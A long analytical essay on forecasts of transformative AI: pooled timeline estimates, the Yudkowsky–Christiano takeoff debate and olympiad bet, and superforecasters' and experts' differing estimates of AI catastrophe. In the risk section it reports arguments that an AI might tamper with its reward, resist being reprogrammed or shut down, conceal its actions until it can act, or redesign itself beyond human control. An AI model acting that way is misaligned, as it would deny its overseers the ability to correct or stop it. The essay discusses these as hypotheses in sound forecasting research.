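The choice of weights can change the result a lot. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. The first person's weights give a pooled chance of nearly 70% by 2100, while the second person's give 33%, which puts the median after 2100. Epoch AI considered the choice of pooling rule even more important than the weights, but both rules give 51% with the rounded figures for 2100.

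The judgment-based medians all fall between 2039 and 2060, so no set of weights can produce a pooled median outside that range. Three of the five are earlier than every model's median. The forecasters behind those three must have relied on something outside the models or put different numbers into them. Epoch AI could not tell which, but thought most were probably extrapolating from recent progress in machine learning.

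### Who has to prove what?

Whether a person relies on base rates or on evidence from current AI depends partly on which forecast they start from and how much evidence they need to move away from it.

Karnofsky's 2021 post *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* responds to people who thought that expecting transformative AI this century was so extraordinary that only overwhelming evidence could justify it. The philosopher William MacAskill developed one version of this objection, which starts from the very large number of people who may live in the future. If history could continue for thousands of centuries, living in the most influential one would be a remarkable coincidence.

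Karnofsky replied that this century is already known to be unusual. Economic growth of 2% a year is recent, though it feels normal, and he had calculated that 8,200 more years of it would make the economy about 10⁷⁰ times larger, a factor roughly equal to the number of atoms in the galaxy. The present period must therefore be a small, exceptional part of any long history. This weakens the claim that a dramatic change is almost impossible, but it does not show that AI will cause one or that it will come before 2100.

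Davidson's model provides a starting point for calculating how strong the evidence for Karnofsky's forecasts must be. An XPT team's summary of Karnofsky's reasoning, quoted by Hadshar, gives the model's probabilities of transformative AI as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving from 8% to Karnofsky's minimum of 10% by 2036 requires evidence that is only about 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it does not. The ratio must be almost 7 to move from 13% to 50% by 2060, and 8 to move from 20% to two thirds by 2100.

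The claim that transformative AI might arrive within 15 years therefore needs very little evidence. Someone who accepts Davidson's base rate can decide whether to prepare for that possibility largely without settling the dispute about current AI. The dispute matters much more for estimating a median date.

The evidence for early dates may be weaker than it looks, because people who already consider AI important are more likely to spend years writing detailed reports about it. Readers therefore see many careful arguments for early dates and few against them. Samotsvety's members discussed how much to worry about this before their January update, and still moved their forecasts earlier.

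Alexander objected in Asterisk to treating uncertainty as a reason to shift a forecast in only one direction. Some people argue that because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, it must be far away, while others conclude that it could come at any moment. Both groups find a bias in the forecasts they dislike, such as believing hype or expecting little to change, and correct only for that bias. He thought most such corrections would be worse than the original forecasts, whose makers had usually considered the same biases. He concluded in 2023 that transformative AI would most likely arrive in 10 to 40 years.

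That range fits the judgment-based forecasts and Cotra's model, but not the base-rate models. Alexander left the base-rate models out of his comparison, so his apparent consensus depends on the assumption that evidence about current AI should be given a lot of weight.

### Were the forecasts independent?

Agreement among five forecasts is strong evidence only if the forecasters did not get their views from one another, and several of the forecasters in Epoch AI's table got theirs that way.

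When Epoch AI's staff gave weight to Karnofsky's forecast and Cotra's personal forecast, they were partly counting Cotra's biological anchors model again. Her personal forecast came from that model, with new inputs. The XPT team's summary shows that Karnofsky, who worked with her at Open Philanthropy, drew on her model, Davidson's model and surveys of AI researchers. Versions of all three have their own rows in the table.

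Samotsvety recruited members partly from Metaculus, so some people could have contributed to both forecasts. Most of the group had at least read a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and they discussed it section by section over several weeks. Lifland, who wrote up the September forecast, ranked individuals such as Cotra and Carlsmith above his own group as sources he would defer to on AI risk.

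One of the eight January forecasts is almost identical to Epoch AI's row for Karnofsky. The forecast gives 23% by 2030, 44% by 2050 and 67% by 2100, with a median of 2060. The forecaster may have started from a draft of the review, because Karnofsky never published the figures for 2030 and 2050, which come from Epoch AI's curve. The match may also be a coincidence.

Suppose five equally accurate forecasters make errors with a pairwise correlation of ρ. Averaging their forecasts is only as accurate as averaging 5/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, the five forecasts would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Nobody can measure the real correlation between the forecasters' errors, because the event has not happened yet.

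Choosing the best-informed forecasters meant choosing people who had read the same things. The survey respondents were probably the least influenced by this small circle, since few researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences had reason to read its reports. Epoch AI's staff gave them the lowest weight of the five. Lifland discounted such surveys on the grounds that most AI experts do not consider it their job to think about very powerful AI. He also gave little weight to Metaculus, guessing that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report.

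Forecasters who read the same sources sometimes reached different dates. XPT teams also cited Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey, and one argued for deferring to people who had studied the question at length. The superforecasters gave only a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. The AI experts in the tournament gave 46%, though only five of them answered. Epoch AI wrote its review before these results were public. A row for the superforecasters would have shown much less agreement among the judgment-based forecasts.

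### How the dates moved before and after 2022

Dates on Metaculus had already swung widely before 2022. According to Alexander, the median for the easier of its two AGI questions started at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, rose again, and dropped sharply around April 2022. Users who explained the last drop mostly cited PaLM, which had confirmed that larger models kept improving as scaling laws implied. Alexander complained that forecasters had taken 20 years off the date, put 15 back for almost no reason, and then gone lower than before because of papers that confirmed what most of them already believed. He summed up Metaculus' record on AI by quoting with approval Kokotajlo's comment that people sometimes change their forecasts because they have thought harder about the arguments, and that dramatic releases often prompt this thinking.

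ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely moved the easier question. The table compares the 2022 medians with the latest ones from Metaculus and AI Impacts.

| Forecast | Median in 2022 | Latest median | Date of latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | 2028 | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2040 | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2059 | 2042 | December 2024 |
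| AI Impacts, all occupations automatable | 2164 | 2098 | December 2024 |

All four dates moved earlier, although time passing without AGI should by itself have made forecasters slightly less confident of an early date. Epoch AI's judgment pool had given a 10% chance of AGI by 2025. Ruling out arrival by 2025 lowers the chance by 2030 from 25% to (25 − 10)/90, or 17%. The forecasters must have seen enough new evidence, or changed their reasoning enough, to outweigh this effect.

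The median forecast on the harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, moved back and forth. It was January 2032 in December 2024 and April 2030 by February 2025. By July 2025 it was back at 2033, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, and it stayed near there until the second half of 2026. Forecasters can have good reasons to reverse themselves, but these swings are a reason not to read much into a few months' change.

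The forecast for the easier question has stayed within about a year of 2028 in most of the available readings since 2022, so the gap between the dates for the two definitions has shrunk from twelve years to three. In October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system would arrive by 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some may have thought that a qualifying system already existed, while others had probably not updated their forecasts.

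Experts can still give much later dates when the target is more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050. AGI here meant AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The institute's write-up, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), adds that the date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same assumption. Their XPT date had been 2060, but that was for a system passing four specific tests, so the gap between the two dates does not measure how much their views changed.

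### The AI Futures forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland now make detailed forecasts at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and their dates are among the earliest. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He counts this milestone as reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

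In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple version of the calculation. It starts with how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. If AI made programmers only 20% faster in August 2026, which is near the top of the range METR had measured, the date would be a year later.

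Kokotajlo was encouraged that methods based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete all gave nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so the results are less independent than they look. He also partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher when he chose the five-month doubling time. The group acknowledged that it might have been biased towards confirming its existing views, though it had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

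The group's forecasts moved much further in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029.

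These dates are conditional on no government or company deliberately slowing development, whereas Metaculus users must allow for that possibility. They also concern AI research, which is narrower than all human work. The group's members gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar jobs would exist before 2028.

Other recent commentators disagree about whether the group has gone too far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This supports earlier dates than most superforecasters give, but not necessarily dates as early as 2027. The blog post *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027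 at somewhat below 50%, and suggests that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that these forecasts rely too much on tests with clear right answers. Records of work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had predicted. The post uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable records, while METR's estimate of the speed-up covers only Anthropic. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect a real difference between companies, and comparable records from Anthropic could help settle whether it does.

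## The dispute over gradual or abrupt progress

Forecasters who agree on a date for human-level AI can still disagree about how much warning people will get. They call the change from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it "takeoff". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, and Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed it again with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and they published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

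Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the economy before anyone could build one capable of taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought such a system could appear while the economy still looked ordinary. Both thought AI would eventually change the world very quickly. Christiano argued that a "slow" takeoff meant larger effects sooner, because people would be using very powerful systems before superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky replied that these effects would come sooner only relative to superintelligence, which people with Christiano's view usually expected later.

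### Christiano's test

Christiano had proposed a test in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3% or 4% in 2021, so if he was right, several years of extraordinary growth would warn people before the one-year doubling.

Past growth mostly fits this prediction. *Hyperbolic growth*, an earlier post on Christiano's blog, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. No doubling was more than three times as fast as the one before it. Kokotajlo looked further back for exceptions, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, was probably one, although records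 from that time are sparse.

Christiano argued mainly from incentives. Because developers try to make AI useful, a slightly worse version of any very powerful system should already be worth a lot. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

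Yudkowsky answered that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might not have even 10% of the effect. For example, he said, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait to act until it could hide everything.

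He also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's early achievements out of the economic statistics. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He thought a company might develop a true self-driving car years before regulators approved it, and that the world could end during those years.

His third reason was self-improvement, which he compared to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, with the number of neutrons falling by a factor of 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, the number grows by the same factor. Similarly, an AI that is slightly better at improving AI could have a vastly larger effect.

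Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they could improve it. He saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in seconds. He thought AI would double the speed of research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. His gradual takeoff could therefore still be short. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years.

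*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a flaw in the test. AI can improve steadily and still have little effect on total output until it makes up a large part of the economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI produces 1% of world output and its output quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The world economy then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. Over the four years before that last one, it grows by only 79% in total. Christiano's prediction fails, although AI's output follows the same trend throughout.

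### Evolution, AlphaGo and GPT-3

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost none of our technology. Evolution changes few genes at a time, so a fairly small change in design must have made many new abilities possible at once.

Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology, and that traits nobody is optimizing often change abruptly. Because AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this was a reason AI might develop differently, but not a reason to assume it would. He is right that human evolution shows an abrupt jump is possible, but a single case is weak evidence about how likely one is when companies are competing to find every useful improvement.

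Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo a sharp break in the trend. In a second discussion published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was still overestimating the jump. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's progress largely to money, because DeepMind had put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time anyone could build a decisive AI, so no company could pull ahead in this way.

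Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right approach. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane while people were spending far more on other kinds of transport. He argued that a trillion-dollar AI industry could similarly overlook the approach that mattered, and that a small group could then get far ahead by using it.

The argument over GPT-3 was mostly in the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion. Matthew Barnett posted a chart of language models' results on a standard test of predicting text. GPT-3 was only about one or two years ahead of the trend, so he did not consider it a shocking discontinuity. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that hardly anyone cared about GPT-3's score on this test. He said that its abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, had surprised people, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which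 score.

Both descriptions are accurate, as they were for other emergent abilities. Yudkowsky said that someone might be able to point to smooth underlying trends even as the world ended. This makes his view hard to refute with a chart, but it also means that a smooth trend is a useful warning only if forecasters know which point on it matters.

### Jumps in past technologies

Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts had looked for abrupt progress in other technologies. It measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to produce the same improvement. For example, if a ship's speed had been rising by 1% a year and a new engine suddenly tripled it, the jump would be about 110 years, because 1.01¹¹⁰ is about 3.

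*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. It identifies ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, which it calls "large" and "robust" discontinuities. Another five were robust but produced between ten and a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) counts 53 smaller or less robust discontinuities in all.

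Some of the jumps were very large. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress* puts the gain from the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, at 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. The second cable, in 1866, added another 1,335 years' worth.

These results count against the claim that technology always improves smoothly. The team was looking for discontinuities and could find several in the same trend, so the results do not mean that ten of every 37 technologies have a large jump. They also do not show that a jump in one measure produces a jump in the economy. World output took 40 years to double after 1860, compared with 100 years for the previous doubling, so growth sped up, but by a far smaller factor than messages did. Yudkowsky could use the study to argue that decisive inventions can appear abruptly, and Christiano could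 use it to argue that their economic effects still take time.

### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to name a prediction on which they differed. He complained that Yudkowsky described people with Christiano's views as "caught flat-footed" by events that Yudkowsky himself had not forecast. Yudkowsky thought such a prediction was hard to find because both of them would predict the next few years by extending straight lines. He expected business as usual until the world suddenly started to end, while Christiano expected the same trends to continue until they transformed the world.

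Yudkowsky thought a world-ending AI system could appear without warning, but he didn't predict that earlier products would suddenly earn huge sums, because he expected regulation to hold them back. That ruled out an obvious subject for a bet. The arrival of a world-ending system would be the clearest evidence for his view, but it would leave little time to pay him if he had bet on it.

Yudkowsky's forecasts were also broad. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding system, stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano expected Codex's annual value to start below $10 million and then double each year. Settling a bet between a narrow forecast and a broad one takes many questions. Christiano suggested finding five surprising events that Yudkowsky considered 20% likely and Christiano considered 5% likely. If the events were independent and none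 happened, the result would favour Christiano by (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4 to one. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by about two to one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also judged individual results differently. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky offered EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, as possible proof that Christiano was wrong about modern AI. Neither had forecast when such a program would appear, so there was no prediction to score.

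Christiano later offered a bet on economic growth in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave a 25% chance that automation would produce four consecutive years of more than 10% growth before 2045. Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

### The olympiad bet

The exception was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In the comments on their first debate, Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, then raised his estimate to 8% after seeing from past exams that solving four of the six problems was sometimes enough. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, because he thought theorem-proving might need just one key idea, as Go had. The Metaculus forecast was also about 8%, and the XPT's superforecasters later gave 2.3%.

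In early 2022 Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Math Olympiad could earn gold under the exam's time limits. They staked credibility instead of money. The deadline was not entirely clear, since both men had also mentioned the end of 2025. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, Christiano said he preferred the stricter version, which required the AI to exist before the exam.

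In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a researcher who said the model worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also announced a gold-level result. The Manifold question resolved "yes", and a commenter on the bet reports that Christiano confirmed this. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. This forecast did better, because neither system solved the sixth problem.

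Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds favoring one forecaster over the other by the ratio of the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcome. The table assumes the observer initially trusted both forecasters equally.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Resulting trust in Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 2.0 | 67% |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 0.91 | 48% |

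Christiano described the factor of two between the probabilities as one "bit" of credit. That credit is fully deserved only if the probabilities followed from the two theories of takeoff, and they mostly didn't. Christiano called the bet a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and little money had gone into theorem-proving.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% reflected their theories, and that otherwise the chance of gold is 12% under either theory. The probability of gold is then 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 12% = 13% under Yudkowsky's theory and 11% under Christiano's. The ratio falls to 1.18, so a gold would raise an observer's confidence in Yudkowsky's theory from 50% to only 54%. A commenter on the bet thought a ratio of about 1.05 was justified.

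Christiano himself planned a larger update. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended on where people put their engineering effort and not only on smooth scaling. This change implies that he considered gold about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would not. He would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

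### What later evidence adds

World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, let alone a one-year period, so Christiano's test is still open. Investment has moved in the direction he predicted. In 2021 he guessed that companies were spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before a decisive system appeared. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure covers more than AI research, but spending on this scale makes it less likely that one company could outspend a neglected field, as happened with AlphaGo. Most of the money could still be going to the wrong approach, a possibility Yudkowsky raised.

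AI companies' revenue also grew visibly before any decisive system appeared, as Christiano expected. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's combined revenue grew nearly fivefold during 2025, but was only about 0.03% of world output at the end of the year. If it somehow kept growing at this rate, world output might double in one year without having first doubled in four, as in the invented example. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's effect because competition can keep prices far below the value customers receive.

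METR's measurements of task length show rapid but fairly regular progress. In January 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks that AI could complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The faster growth was spread over many models from several companies instead of arriving in one jump. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours, so a sudden improvement beyond that length might not show up. The measurements also don't establish how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can improve itself without people.

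Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later analysis found a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress on the index sped up once and then continued at a steady rate. But a combined score can hide jumps in particular abilities, and nobody knows how many points separate a useful assistant from a system that could take over the world.

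The most relevant measurements are of how much AI speeds up AI research, because both men expected this to matter before the end. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the gain, which implies that AI alone made progress there about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the first doubling Christiano described, but he meant the whole field, and METR's estimate was very uncertain.

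Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Steady improvement can produce a rise this abrupt when many tasks are of similar difficulty and the model becomes good enough for all of them at about the same time. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains the feedback loop by imagining that AI does 1% of the work of building the next AI, then 2%, 5% or 50%. The share of work AI does is different from the gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

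So far, AI has contributed to research gradually and with plenty of warning, which fits Christiano's account better than one in which AI jumps suddenly from useless to decisive. But its effect on world output has meanwhile remained tiny, as Yudkowsky expected. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, there will be no time for world output to double over four years beforehand. Christiano's prediction about output could then come true only if such a system took several more years to transform the economy.

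## The dispute between superforecasters and AI experts over risk

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how much warning people would get before AI became dangerous. In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts estimated how likely an AI disaster was, and the two groups gave very different answers.

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the medians published by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar.

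| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

(The institute's summaries count 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the whole tournament. Since 88 superforecasters answered these questions, the summaries evidently swap the two totals.)

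The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is eight times as high. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The groups differ much less on this, so most of their disagreement is about whether AI will kill a large part of humanity at all.

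Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

### How much depends on when AI arrives

AI that arrives earlier has more time to do harm before 2100, so the groups' different forecasts of when it will arrive could explain part of the gap in their risk estimates. The superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass the tournament's four tests of advanced AI was 2060. According to Hadshar, the AI experts' median was 2046, with a 90% interval from 2029 to 2100, though only nine experts answered.

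After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. The table compares their answers with their tournament forecasts.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

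Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a modest part of the gap, which shrinks only a little when both groups assume the same deadline. The comparison is rough because the later questions asked about "human extinction" without specifying the cause. If participants counted every cause, the superforecasters' 1% only equals the tournament median for extinction from all causes. In that case, assuming AGI may barely have raised their estimate.

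### Paying people to persuade

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer they came. The organizers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

Participants wrote more than five million words of argument. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, reports that the organizers had expected this to bring the two groups closer together, but that participants disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months.

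Some participants later gave practical reasons why the experts and superforecasters failed to converge. By the time the two groups began talking to each other, they had worked for months and many were tired. Posting in the forum was optional, and long comment threads suited the subject badly. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to converge is therefore weaker evidence of deep disagreement than four months of debate would suggest.

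The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts. But superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. They predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did. Participants whose own opinions are close to a group's median can also guess that median more easily, so a good score may partly reflect having typical opinions.

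### The arguments on each side

Each team summarized its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. The lower forecasts came mainly from superforecasters and the higher ones mainly from experts.

Many arguments for low risk were about logistics. To cause extinction, AI would have to kill about eight billion people, including those in very isolated places. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, which would be enough to keep humanity above the extinction threshold. Another team argued that an AI at war with powerful countries would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons.

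Others replied that AI could kill the villagers without hunting them. It might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet so that its computers ran better. This is a reasonable answer if AI becomes powerful enough to change the whole planet. But the survival of remote villagers matters much less to the catastrophe forecasts, and the experts' median there was still nearly six times the superforecasters'.

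The two sides also disagreed about how people would respond. Sceptics expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to resist a hostile AI. They thought AI would help defenders as well as attackers, for example by speeding up vaccine development. They also expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it away from critical systems. More worried participants thought operators would hand control to AI because it would be so much more efficient. They added that safety research was progressing more slowly than AI itself, and that a single careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

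The experts' case relied more on features that set AI apart from other technologies. One team's AI expert argued that tampering with a reward might be easier for a system trained to maximize it than earning it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down, so it would have a reason to stop them. Another team thought AI of roughly human ability might redesign itself repeatedly until people could no longer control it.

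The argument about rewards doesn't require AI to have ill intent, so the common reply that it would have none doesn't answer the argument. A better reply is that the argument has several steps, and AI developers could intervene at any of them. Sceptics also pointed to the poor record of earlier predictions about AI and to how rarely anything kills a tenth of humanity. Those who expected more danger thought this history was weak evidence about a technology that could act on its own.

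### Samotsvety's much higher estimates

Forecasters with strong track records disagreed about how dangerous AI is. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Samotsvety published estimates much higher than the superforecasters' low figures.

The group's members had strong forecasting records, and a few were superforecasters. Some had joined through social connections, so the group calculated separate results for five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many people in the movement worry about AI.

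| Question | All 11 members | The five less engaged members | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |

Samotsvety combined the forecasts by removing the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The members' forecasts varied widely, even though the group was small and had discussed a long report on AI risk together.

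These numbers aren't directly comparable with the XPT's. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend gain power over humanity, but they might leave most people alive. An existential catastrophe can likewise be a permanent loss of humanity's prospects without extinction. The takeover question also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before sufficiently advanced AI existed.

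The most comparable estimates are Samotsvety's 38% for catastrophe and the XPT superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100, since both assume AGI by 2070. A commenter on the institute's later work thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of any kind. Applying that ratio to Samotsvety's figure gives about 8%, still far above 1%. Part of the remaining difference could be because Samotsvety's question set no deadline for the catastrophe. Differences in definition seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

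### Whose numbers deserve more weight?

The XPT's organizers recruited experts by contacting existential risk organizations, universities and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, so the experts were not a random sample of people who know about AI. Across all fields, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

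People who consider AI dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers, so a group of such experts should give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap between experts and superforecasters. AI Impacts recruited researchers by their publications, and in 2022 these researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The XPT's experts gave 3% for a narrower outcome.

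Superforecasters had proved their skill mostly on questions about politics and economics that settled within months. That record shows they can weigh evidence and avoid overreacting to news, but it is a much weaker reason to think they can forecast an unprecedented technology 80 years ahead.

Neither group had practice with very small probabilities. Morris notes that people usually treat such risks as zero, but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. In a survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more experience with probabilities, but nobody had measured it. In the first round, individual superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction by 2030 ranged from 0% to 21.9%. Their median of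 0.0001% is therefore better read as "extremely unlikely" than as a measured risk of one in a million.

### Did the more accurate forecasters worry less?

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 nearer-term questions in 2025, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer one group's risk estimates over the other's.

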